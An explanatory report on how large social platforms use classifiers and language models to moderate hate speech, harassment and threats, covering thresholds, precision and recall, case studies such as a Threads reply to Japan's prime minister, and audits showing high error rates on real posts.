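# Automated moderation of harmful speech on large social platforms: how often it errs and what that means for abuse of public figures

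## How do platforms use classifiers to moderate speech?

In content moderation, a platform checks users' posts against its rules and decides what to do with them. Large social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) receive far more posts than people could read, so they rely on classifiers, which are machine-learning models that score or label a post by how likely it is to break a rule. The platform may delete a high-scoring post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board is an independent panel of human-rights experts that hears appeals against decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

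A classifier can wrongly flag a joke or political criticism, and it can miss a death threat. A platform can choose, within limits, which of these mistakes a given classifier makes more often, and much of the argument about automated moderation is about that choice.

### Abuse in the rules and in the law

Platform rules distinguish between hate speech, harassment and threats, which people often confuse in everyday conversation. Hate speech attacks people for a protected trait such as race, religion or gender. Harassment is abuse aimed at a particular person, whether or not it refers to such a trait. A threat, in Meta's wording, expresses "an intention, aspiration or call for violence against a target". Platforms mostly allow the large amount of speech that is merely offensive. For example, calling a minister a useless liar is rude but breaks no rule, while calling people of her religion vermin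 is hate speech. Sending her forty insults in one night from the same account is harassment, and telling her that someone will be waiting outside her office with a knife is a threat.

Some classifiers score different kinds of harmful speech separately. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, a 2024 study of toxic tweets, used Google's Perspective, which returns separate scores for identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, as well as for general and severe toxicity. With only a single overall score, a politician deciding whether to call the police could not tell a threat from a swear word.

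A platform's rules are also distinct from the law. Illegal hate speech in the European Union means public incitement to violence or hatred, as the European Commission summarises it, and a slur can break a platform's rule without meeting that definition. In practice the private rules do nearly all the work: platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, by the European Commission's count. The order of business at X reflects this. Its reviewers first assess a reported post under the company's rules, and turn to local law only if they find no breach that would justify removing the post worldwide, according to X's *DSA Transparency Report*. (The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU law that obliges platforms to publish such reports.)

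These private rules are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's, which is about the length of a short novella. Any person or automated system that moderates a Facebook post has to apply Meta's policy.

### A reply to a prime minister

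In January 2024 a user of Threads, Meta's text-based network, replied to a post about a fundraising scandal in the party of Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister. The user called for an explanation before the legislature, wrote "hah", and added hashtags mocking Kishida as a tax evader in glasses and telling him 死ね ("drop dead" or "die"). The user had fewer than 1,000 followers, and the reply got no likes. The Oversight Board's *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* describes the history of the case.

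At that time, Threads relied on human reviewers alone to handle user reports. On a platform that also used automated moderation, software would have assessed this reply first.

The simplest check compares a post with material the platform has already judged. For images and videos, the software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a stored list. X does this with known images of child sexual abuse. Meta keeps "banks" of pictures and videos that its reviewers have already ruled on, and its software acts on later uploads that match. The method is fast and consistent, but it also repeats any mistake in the original ruling. In one case, a reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, and Meta's systems then removed the image across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight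 Board took up the case.

Near-copies are harder to match than exact copies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a false headline about public health. The software should catch a screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top, because the false claim is the same. Another version looks almost identical, but two small word changes have made the headline true. Software that matches loosely enough to catch the screenshot can also remove the accurate version.

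A text reply like the one to Kishida has no picture to match, so platforms can check it against a word list or pattern instead. X uses the term "heuristics" for common behaviours, phrases or keywords typical of a violation. It uses them to react quickly to new forms of abuse, and they can send posts to human reviewers. A list containing 死ね would have caught the reply, but it would also have caught people saying that they were dying of pain, since the phrase is common in Japanese social media and mostly figurative. Word lists also miss posts in which users write "unalive" for death, misspell banned words or replace them with emojis.

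### Training a classifier and reading its score

Unlike a list, a classifier can generalise from examples. People first label thousands of posts as breaking a rule or not. Training software then repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until the model gives high scores to posts marked as violations and low scores to the rest. If training works, the model will also give sensible scores to posts that nobody has labelled.

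How well a classifier works depends heavily on where its labels come from. X trains its models on cases its moderators have reviewed and on random and other samples of posts. The models can use a post's text, attached images and other characteristics. The model that detects abuse was trained on abuse that X had detected in the past, so any kind of abuse that X rarely caught before will also be rare in the training data.

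A classifier usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is easy to misread. The best-known example is Perspective, because outside researchers have used it widely. It defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic, and the 2024 study of toxic tweets interprets its scores the same way. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the scores are not calibrated. If they were, 70% of posts scoring 0.7 would be toxic by some stated standard. According to the paper, Perspective's scores do not correspond to agreement among annotators, prevalence or severity. If that is right, a post scoring 0.9 need not be nastier than one scoring 0.6;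 the higher score means only that the model is more confident the post is toxic.

Perspective also scores a short text in isolation, so "You're finished" gets the same score whether a friend sends it to another after a card game or a stranger sends it to a member of parliament. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, will close the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

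### Language models that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns its rule only from labelled posts, so changing the rule means labelling posts again and retraining, which is slow. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Growing from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

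A large language model can take the written rule as part of its input. Liu and colleagues gave their models an instruction, the policy and the post, along with context such as the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The models wrote out their reasoning step by step and ended with a yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability assigned to that answer. ShieldGemma, a simpler system built on Google's Gemma 2, compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether a text violates the policy, and gives no reasons. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma's standard set-up treats a score of 0.5 or higher as a violation.

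A platform that uses a policy-reading classifier can change the rule by editing a document. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to interpret whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. They describe this as turning a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task. The classifier's results then depend more on how well the policy is written. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and short definitions of Bluesky's labels, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags.

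*Case as Judge* (2026) points out that minor changes in a policy's wording or layout can unintentionally alter a language model's decisions on the same posts. It proposes leaving the model out of the final decision. Instead, the system looks up similar past cases and decides by a vote among their labels, and the platform changes its policy by relabelling the cases. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue more broadly that rules in a prompt cannot fully govern a model's behaviour. In the Bluesky experiment, Majumdar and colleagues asked two openly available models to cite the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts, and each model left about half of the 177 rules uncited. This gives Neumann and Turk's argument only limited support, since many of the rules may not have applied to those posts.

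Reasoning models also produce scores that are hard to use. Their written reasoning has usually settled the answer before they give a final yes or no, so the probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues found that this left little to separate confident correct answers from confident mistakes. On one task, when they required 90% of flags to be correct, the model could find only 5% of the violations. This rose to 59% when they had the model give a first answer, work through some sub-questions and answer again.

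Speed is also a constraint. One of the models that Majumdar and colleagues tested handled about 49 posts with text and images per minute when given the complete policy. The team collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, or roughly 2,600 a minute, so even this fairly small platform would need about fifty copies of the model running at once to keep up. Meta's volume is far larger. This gives companies a reason to mix methods. X's *TERREG Report 2025*, a yearly report on terrorist content, describes a hybrid of machine-learning models, heuristics and large language models, and Meta began moving towards more advanced AI enforcement in 2026.

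### The threshold and the two kinds of error

Platforms must decide how to act on a classifier's score. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. The platform acts when the score exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues set theirs using a batch of labelled test posts, choosing the value that meets a target for the errors the platform will accept.

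In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 posts break a rule, so the prevalence, or share of posts that break the rule, is 3%. That figure is realistic. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe, though they counted pornography and graphic images as well as abuse. A classifier scores all 1,000 posts, and the platform considers three thresholds.

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Flagged correctly | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
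|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 18 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 9 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 27 | 63 | 3 | 30% | 90% |

A false positive is a post that the system flags or removes even though it breaks no rule, and a false negative is a rule-breaking post that the system fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, which is 21 out of 35 at a threshold of 0.7. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags, which is 21 out of 30 at the same threshold.

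Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts missed violations from 18 to 3 but raises wrongful flags from 3 to 63. Every row uses the same classifier, and reducing both errors together would require a better one or more information about each post.

At the start of the Israel-Gaza conflict in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed hate speech, incitement, bullying and graphic violence in posts from the region. According to the Oversight Board, less violating material slipped through, but Meta also wrongly removed a great deal of legitimate material about the war. One such post showed the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's system removed it because of its classifier score and rejected the user's appeal on the same basis, without human review at either stage.

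Accuracy and the false positive rate are easy to confuse with these figures. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the system handles correctly, is nearly useless when violations are rare. A system that flagged nothing would be right about 970 of the 1,000 posts, an accuracy of 97%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the table has a lower accuracy, 93.4%, even though it catches nine in ten violations. The false positive rate, the share of innocent posts that the system flags, can also mislead. At the same threshold, the classifier flags 63 of the 970 innocent posts. A company could truthfully report either that it flags 6.5% of innocent posts, which sounds tolerable, or that 70% of the posts it flags are innocent.

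Precision also depends on the share of incoming posts that break the rule. Suppose the same classifier, with its threshold at 0.7, receives 1,000 posts from a pile-on in which 300 break the rule. If it catches the same share of violations and wrongly flags the same share of innocent posts, it will flag about 210 violations and 10 innocent posts. Its precision will rise from 60% to 95%, even though the classifier has not improved. Precision measured on a test set with a high proportion of abuse is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic.

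Meta uses "prevalence" differently, to mean the share of content views that fall on rule-breaking posts. One threat with a million views counts for more in this measure than a thousand threats with ten views each. The measure is a reasonable way to describe what the average user sees, but it is much less useful for describing what a politician sees when she reads her own replies.

The proactive rate is the share of posts acted on that the platform found before any user reported them. In the example with the threshold at 0.7, suppose the platform removes the 35 flagged posts, then removes one of the nine violations it missed after users report it. The proactive rate is 35 out of 36, or 97%. It doesn't count the other eight violations, which nobody reported, so it can be this high while recall is still 70%.

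Recall takes more work to measure than precision. Before X launches an automated rule, its staff review a sample of detections, which the company says confirms a level of precision. To estimate recall, people have to read posts the model did not flag, and if 3% of posts break the rules, they must read about 1,000 random posts to find 30 violations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of automated system. For the largest platforms, the first period covered by the regulation's reporting templates was the second half of 2025.

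### Acting on a score, or ranking by it

Platforms can do more than remove a post. The EU's reporting template has separate columns for removing a post, disabling access to it, demoting it, restricting it by age, limiting interactions with it and labelling it. A demoted post stays online, but fewer people see it. Users may never learn that their posts were demoted, and the Oversight Board has criticised Meta for demoting posts without explanation. Meta also uses software to warn users who are about to post something that looks like a violation. Over twelve weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered this warning, 17 million of them under the rules on bullying and harassment.

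When a classifier is unsure about a post, platforms can use the score to decide how soon a person reviews it. Meta orders its review queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Before it adopted this ordering, reviewers spent most of their time on content that users had reported, much of it trivial or plainly within the rules.

A platform can wrongly remove far fewer posts if it sends some of the posts its classifier flags to human reviewers instead of removing them all automatically. Suppose that, of the same 1,000 posts, the platform automatically removes only the 15 that score above 0.9 and sends reviewers the 75 that score between 0.5 and 0.9. If the reviewers judge every post correctly, the platform finds 27 of the 30 violations and wrongly removes 3 posts. Automatically removing every post above 0.5 would find the same 27 violations but wrongly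 remove 63 posts. Avoiding those 60 additional wrongful removals requires people to read 75 posts.

If reviewers have time for only 20 of the 75 posts in the queue, ranking the posts by score helps them find more violations. The 20 highest-scoring posts contain 9 violations, and the other 55 contain 6, which stay up. Mistakes in ranking are harder to notice than mistakes in automatic removal because nobody gets a notice when a post is left waiting for review.

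A company can cut back on reviewers or classifiers independently. If it cuts reviewers, as Twitter did in 2022, the classifiers' scores stay the same, but more posts with middling scores go unread unless the company lets software decide those too. If it relies less on classifiers, as Meta did in 2025, it removes fewer posts automatically and depends more on user reports.

A queue that favours widely spread posts will tend to leave some abusive replies for last. A reply with no likes, like the one to Kishida, ranks low on that factor however vicious it is, and the only person who sees it may be the one it abuses.

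### Reports and appeals

Users can report posts that the software misses, but a person may never read the report. If Meta's technology can analyse a reported post, it automatically acts on it or takes no action. To prevent backlogs, Meta also closes some reports without review after 48 hours, unless something keeps them open.

Threads had no such automatic closing in January 2024, and it had a backlog. One user reported the reply to Kishida under the bullying and harassment rules, as a call for the death of a public figure. About three weeks later, a reviewer removed it under the violence and incitement rules instead. The author appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. Both reviewers spoke Japanese and knew the political background. Meta concluded that the phrase was figurative and restored the reply only after the author went to the Oversight Board and the Board selected the case.

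The Board found that Meta's front-line reviewers work from fixed criteria and have no authority to weigh intent or credibility, so a phrase like "drop dead" together with a target is enough for removal. The two reviewers were applying something close to a word list, and their decisions should not be blamed on careless reading. Human review can correct a classifier's mistakes only if reviewers are allowed to consider factors the classifier could not. In three cases about abortion that Gizmodo reported, a Meta classifier for hostile speech flagged the posts, human moderators judged them to be death threats, and Meta reversed itself after the Board stepped in.

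Appeals catch many errors. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have challenged through internal appeals under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission. This is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. Appeals can also supply context that the software lacked. At the Oversight Board's suggestion, Meta began letting users say why they had posted something. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten of the people who appealed used this option. Of those, a third said that the post was a joke, and a fifth said that it was meant to raise awareness.

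Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers. In the Kishida case, the Board warned that when reviewers remove figurative speech under a rigid rule, automation is likely to reproduce and amplify the mistake.

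## How accurate are hate speech classifiers on real posts?

The hate speech classifiers that outsiders can test make many mistakes on ordinary posts. A low threshold makes them flag far more harmless posts than hateful ones, while a high threshold makes them miss most of the hate. Much of the problem is that hate speech is rare. Most test collections obscure this because their creators include a much higher proportion of hate speech than a platform's ordinary traffic contains. The best evidence comes from researchers who started with all public tweets from a single day.

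### A day of tweets

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, used all 375 million public tweets and retweets from the 24 hours beginning on 21 September 2022. An earlier project had collected each one about ten minutes after it appeared. The team excluded retweets and sampled tweets in eight languages and from four countries where most people tweeted in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. They drew 30,000 tweets at random from each of these twelve groups, and another 15,000 from each in a way that favoured tweets with more likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000. The sample does not cover Japanese, the second most common language on the platform.

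Three trained native speakers labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy on hateful conduct as it stood that month. A tweet counted as hateful if it attacked people for a protected trait or promoted violence against them, and any other insult counted as offensive. Each tweet received the majority label, and the first author then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful. In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, the team queried Twitter to see which were still up.

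In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful, or 0.29%. Sixty of them threatened or called for violence. That share comes to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in those languages. The team estimates that a user who read 200 tweets a day in the order they appeared would see a hateful one about every two days.

Prevalence also depends on what counts as hate. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day's tweets, used a wider definition that included attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin". It found that 0.7% of tweets were hateful, more than twice the share under Twitter's policy.

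### What became of the hateful tweets

By February 2023, 144 of the 706 hateful tweets (20.4%) were gone. This is an upper limit on Twitter's enforcement, because the data do not distinguish tweets that Twitter deleted from those that users deleted themselves. Accounts that Twitter had suspended posted 8.6% of the hateful tweets, though Twitter may have suspended some of them for other posts.

The share of hateful tweets that had disappeared ranged from 9% in Portuguese to 26% in English, though the samples were small. In German, only 12 of 74 had disappeared, even though German law at the time allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal content.

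Harmless tweets disappear too, so the team compared hateful tweets with neutral ones, adjusting for factors such as the account's age and number of followers. In the eight languages, hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets and sexual content 17 points more likely. But in the four country samples, hateful tweets were about six points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, a statistically significant difference. Twitter may therefore have acted against some hate, but much less consistently than against scams.

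Twitter's policy called for stronger action against more severe hate, but Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that this happened. Of the 60 violent tweets, 12 were no longer online (20.0%), compared with 132 of the other 646 (20.4%). One violent tweet that was still online called Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, a cockroach, wished death on his soldiers and abused Tutsis. With only 60 violent tweets in the sample, the true removal rate for violent hate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

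Clearly hateful tweets were no more likely to have disappeared than doubtful ones. Of the tweets that all three annotators had called hateful, 20.4% were no longer available, compared with 21.3% of those that only one annotator had.

In the language samples, hateful tweets that drew more likes, replies and shares in their first ten minutes were slightly less likely to disappear. The country samples showed no clear relationship. Two-thirds of hateful tweets drew no response in those ten minutes, while the top 11% drew 80% of the responses. Twitter could have prevented much of the exposure to hate by acting on a fairly small number of tweets.

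The team could not see what Twitter had removed in the ten minutes before collection. To get some idea, they searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people, and found several genuine examples still online. Elon Musk bought Twitter during the five months, in late October 2022. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of what they found to the moderation team he inherited, which stayed in place for about the first month after the tweets appeared. Their figures do not measure the effect of the staff cuts that followed.

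These results describe Twitter's moderation as a whole, including user reports, human review and the company's choices about which posts to act on. A classifier may have given many of the tweets that stayed up a high score without anyone acting on it.

### Classifiers on the same tweets

The team ran publicly available classifiers on the random samples to see how much of the hate speech they could detect. These included up to five of the most downloaded open models for each language and the identity-attack score from Google's Perspective. The team also gave GPT-5.1, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2025, a definition of hate speech and asked it for a yes or no on each tweet. Twitter's own classifiers were private and may have been better, partly because Twitter could also use a user's history and the rest of the conversation.

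No classifier had both high precision and high recall at any threshold in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1 also had high recall only where its precision was very low. Its instructions may have caused some of the wrong flags, since they told it to count "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group" as hate. They were also much shorter than a real platform policy, and short definitions led to many extra flags in Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky experiment.

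Tonneau and colleagues summarise each of the other classifiers by its average precision. This is the mean of the precision values obtained by going down the list of tweets from highest score to lowest and calculating the precision so far at each hateful tweet. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that ordered the tweets at random would score about the same as the prevalence, roughly 0.003. The table gives the best result for each language.

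| Language | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Prevalence | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 |

Perspective did best in every language, even in Turkish, which it does not officially support. Its English score of 0.11 is nearly 60 times better than chance, but it still means that about nine in ten of its flags were wrong, averaged over the whole range of recall. The scores for Portuguese and Indonesian are based on fewer than 40 hateful tweets each, so small differences between languages mean little.

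Classifier scores are more useful for deciding which tweets reviewers should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At 0.29% prevalence, a million tweets would include 2,900 hateful ones. A team that read the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets would find about 1,450 of them, or one in every 22 tweets read. If the team picked tweets at random, it would have to read about 345 to find each hateful one. The study also simulates how many reviewers such a system would need and what they would cost.

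*HateDay* calculated that, under its wider definition of hate, reviewing the top 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Reviewing the top 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most of them, but only 40% in Turkish.

### The arithmetic of rare posts

Precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually hateful, falls as hateful posts become rarer, and at the prevalence found on Twitter it is severely reduced. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million posts with a prevalence of 0.29%, it catches 2,320 of the 2,900 hateful posts but also flags 9,971 of the 997,100 harmless ones. About 19% of the 12,291 flagged posts are therefore hateful.

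The next table applies the same invented classifier to a million posts at other levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Hateful posts | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% (Portuguese tweets) | 1,100 | 880 | 9,989 | 8% |
| 0.29% (average of eight languages) | 2,900 | 2,320 | 9,971 | 19% |
| 0.60% (French tweets) | 6,000 | 4,800 | 9,940 | 33% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
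| 50% (a balanced test set) | 500,000 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Moderate improvements to the classifier do not help much when hate speech is rare. At a prevalence of 0.29%, halving the share of harmless posts it flags would raise its precision from 19% to only 32%. It could wrongly flag only about one in 3,900 harmless posts if nine in ten of its flags were to be right.

Hate is rarer in real posts than in benchmarks, which explains part of the gap between classifiers' results on the two. *HateDay* found that classifiers' average precision was 87% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences designed to test particular skills, 40% on datasets collected by academics, and 9% on random tweets. Perspective's scores in English were 95%, 59% and 10%, respectively. Average precision falls when hate is rarer, even if a classifier treats each post the same way, so the drop does not prove that classifiers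 handle real tweets worse. But *HateDay* also examined the errors, and many of them followed a pattern.

### Harmless posts that look hateful

Insults and swearing cause the most false positives. On average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores were offensive without attacking anyone for a protected trait, according to Tonneau and colleagues. A reply like "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" would fall into this category. Classifiers learn to associate hate with aggressive words, but people use the same words about referees, flatmates and politicians. Offensive tweets also greatly outnumber hateful ones. *HateDay* found 2.5 times as many in French and 19 times as many in Portuguese.

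Some false positives mention hate without expressing it. In one tweet, a user asked whether it was "the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'", repeating the word that made the reported remark hateful. Another tweet, which called emigration a catastrophe, scored highly, although it would have been an attack only if the user had written "immigration". There were also replies such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", which might or might not be hateful, depending on a conversation that was not part of the classifier's input.

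Word lists are even worse at this. Tonneau and colleagues searched for nine violent phrases that were meant to be unambiguous, but only 5 of the 90 matching tweets were actually violent hate.

Classifiers can rate a post as more hateful just because it names a group. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five moderation services that companies sell or give to other websites: Perspective and services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud business. They found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five flagged too much harmless material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech, in which people challenge hate and often repeat its words.

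This pattern can come from the training data. If most posts about Muslims in a dataset are attacks on them, a model can score well by treating the word "Muslim" as a sign of an attack. It can also learn the quirks of a few prolific authors. Hartmann and colleagues note that in one widely used dataset of tweets, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a tool that lets streamers on Twitch automatically hold back abusive messages that viewers post in chat during a broadcast. The researchers had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets in private streams, so that nobody else saw them.

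The researchers then took 20 sensitive phrases and had a language model write harmless sentences around them, meant to educate or empower. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These rates apply to sentences written to contain the phrases most likely to trigger AutoMod. Across the four datasets, AutoMod wrongly blocked about 16% of harmless comments, and most of the wrongly blocked comments came from a set written to fool classifiers.

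### Hate without slurs

AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful comments, even with all its filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest. Its results varied widely across the four datasets.

| Dataset | What it contains | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | Sentences written to fool classifiers | 54% | 41% |
| SBIC | Real posts, counted as hateful if every annotator found them offensive | 42% | 19% |
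| ToxiGen | Machine-written hate, mostly without slurs | 86% | 7% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Coded hate from Twitter | 70% | 6% |
| All four | | 56% | 22% |

The two lowest rows contain implicit or coded hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or insinuation. For example, ToxiGen includes the claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. This is plainly racist but contains no slur and doesn't name a race.

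To check whether AutoMod was simply detecting slurs, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts that it had missed and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. It also ignored the surrounding conversation, blocking the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the bots posted them alone or with harmless messages in between.

Stricter settings made little difference. On coded hate from Twitter, recall rose only from 5.3% at the lowest active setting to 6.4% at the highest. A lower threshold helps only if the violations already score higher than most harmless posts. If a classifier scores a coded insult about melanin as harmless, it will miss the insult at any reasonable threshold.

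All five commercial services also let through too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, although Hartmann and colleagues found OpenAI's and Amazon's slightly better overall. Neither audit used random samples of a platform's traffic, so 22% is not an estimate of how much hate AutoMod catches in ordinary use. The audits are better evidence of the kinds of hate that such systems miss. Both tested only text, and the Twitch audit tested only English.

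In the random tweets, attacks on political groups were especially likely to go undetected. *HateDay* found that, among hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores, political targets were over-represented in ten of the twelve languages and countries, and attacks over gender in seven. Classifiers usually found attacks over religion and race more easily. The researchers suggest that these differences reflect what academics have chosen to collect. Political hate is much rarer in research datasets than it was on Twitter, so a classifier trained on them would have had few examples like "Greens are vermin" to learn from.

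### Dialects and weaker languages

Dialect can mislead a classifier, just as the name of a group can. Hartmann and colleagues describe earlier research in which features of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of the English white Americans typically write. A model trained on such labels may flag a harmless post because of the author's dialect. People who write in that dialect then lose more posts to moderation, even if they break the rules no more often than anyone else.

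Classifiers also tend to do worse outside the major European languages. In *HateDay*, the best average precision was 23% across English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and German, but only 9% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The amount of labelled data does not explain this gap very well. French had the best results of the eight languages, but the team found only 18,071 labelled examples in French, compared with 590,142 in English and 464,260 in Arabic.

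The relevance of training data may matter more than its quantity. Classifiers did better in languages and countries where the groups that research datasets focus on were also the main targets of hate on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled examples had no significant relationship with performance. These findings cover only twelve languages and countries, and the best classifier in most of them was Perspective, which did not come out of academic research, so the academic datasets are at best a rough guide to its training data.

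Newer language models have not removed the gap. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports tests of Anthropic's Claude and of models based on Meta's Llama in English, French and Greek. All the models had lower precision in Greek because they flagged too many texts as hateful. Claude caught more of the hateful Greek texts than KriKri, a Llama-based model, but it also wrongly flagged more texts.

### When annotators disagree

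All of these figures depend on taking the annotators' labels as correct, and annotators often disagree. In *HateDay*, all three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are so obviously harmless that annotators would agree on them almost automatically.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between annotators. It is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. In the 2026 study, kappa was 0.50 for the choice between hateful, offensive and neutral, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. Tonneau and colleagues compared 423 hateful tweets by how many annotators had originally called them hateful. All three had done so for only 103 tweets. For 169 tweets only one had, so the final label depended on later discussion or on the first author's check.

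Some of a classifier's apparent errors are therefore posts on which reasonable people differ. In *HateDay*, annotators were more likely to have disagreed about the hateful tweets that classifiers missed. But disagreement cannot explain all the poor results. Classifiers did worst in Turkish, where annotators agreed most, with a kappa of 0.65. Spanish had the second-best average precision even though its annotators agreed least, at 0.36.

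Measured accuracy depends on how hate speech is defined, as well as on individual judgement. One open classifier, trained on Nigerian tweets, had an average precision of 31% on Nigerian tweets in *HateDay*, compared with 9% for Perspective. *HateDay* had partly based its annotation guidelines on the definition used to train that classifier. When the 2026 study labelled hate according to Twitter's policy instead, the classifier no longer beat Perspective, which scored 5%. A platform that adopts a classifier built on somebody else's definition could see a similar drop.

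### Newer language models

Several 2026 studies report much better results for language models, but usually on selected posts. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compares models that anyone can download with leading commercial ones on posts from Bluesky. The downloadable models caught 81% to 97% of harmful posts and left alone 91% to 100% of harmless ones. The commercial models did about equally well, catching 72% to 98% of harmful posts and leaving alone 93% to 99% of harmless ones.

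These results look much better than AutoMod's 22%, but the researchers analysed only 3,306 of the 1.6 billion posts they had collected, and they did not test the models on a sample where harmful posts were as rare as in ordinary traffic. Suppose a model caught 90% of hateful posts and left alone 95% of harmless ones, both within the ranges for the downloadable models. In a million posts with a prevalence of 0.29%, it would flag 2,610 hateful posts and 49,855 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be right. A model at the very top of the range, which wrongly flags almost no harmless posts, could have high precision even on ordinary traffic. That would depend heavily on whether it left alone 99% or 99.9% of harmless posts, a difference that a test on a few thousand posts can barely measure.

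Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on a random sample and found that its precision was very low. The test covered one model with one short prompt, so a newer model or fuller instructions might do better.

Random samples of ordinary posts can also show how much a working system misses. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) evaluates Bluesky's own labelling of harmful posts, including pornography and graphic images as well as abuse. Of 1,000 posts that the service had labelled, about 84% were labelled correctly. To estimate recall, the researchers separately checked 1,000 random posts from 2025 and found that the service had caught only 22% of the harmful ones. That estimate is imprecise because a random sample this size is likely to contain few harmful posts. If about 27 of the 1,000 were harmful, as Majumdar and colleagues found in a random sample of the same size,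 the service caught about six of them.

The Bluesky study also found that most abuse came in replies, which made up 79% of the posts labelled intolerant, 97% of those labelled rude and 85% of those labelled threatening. A reply is often impossible to judge without the post it answers, and the comparison of downloadable and commercial models left out replies.

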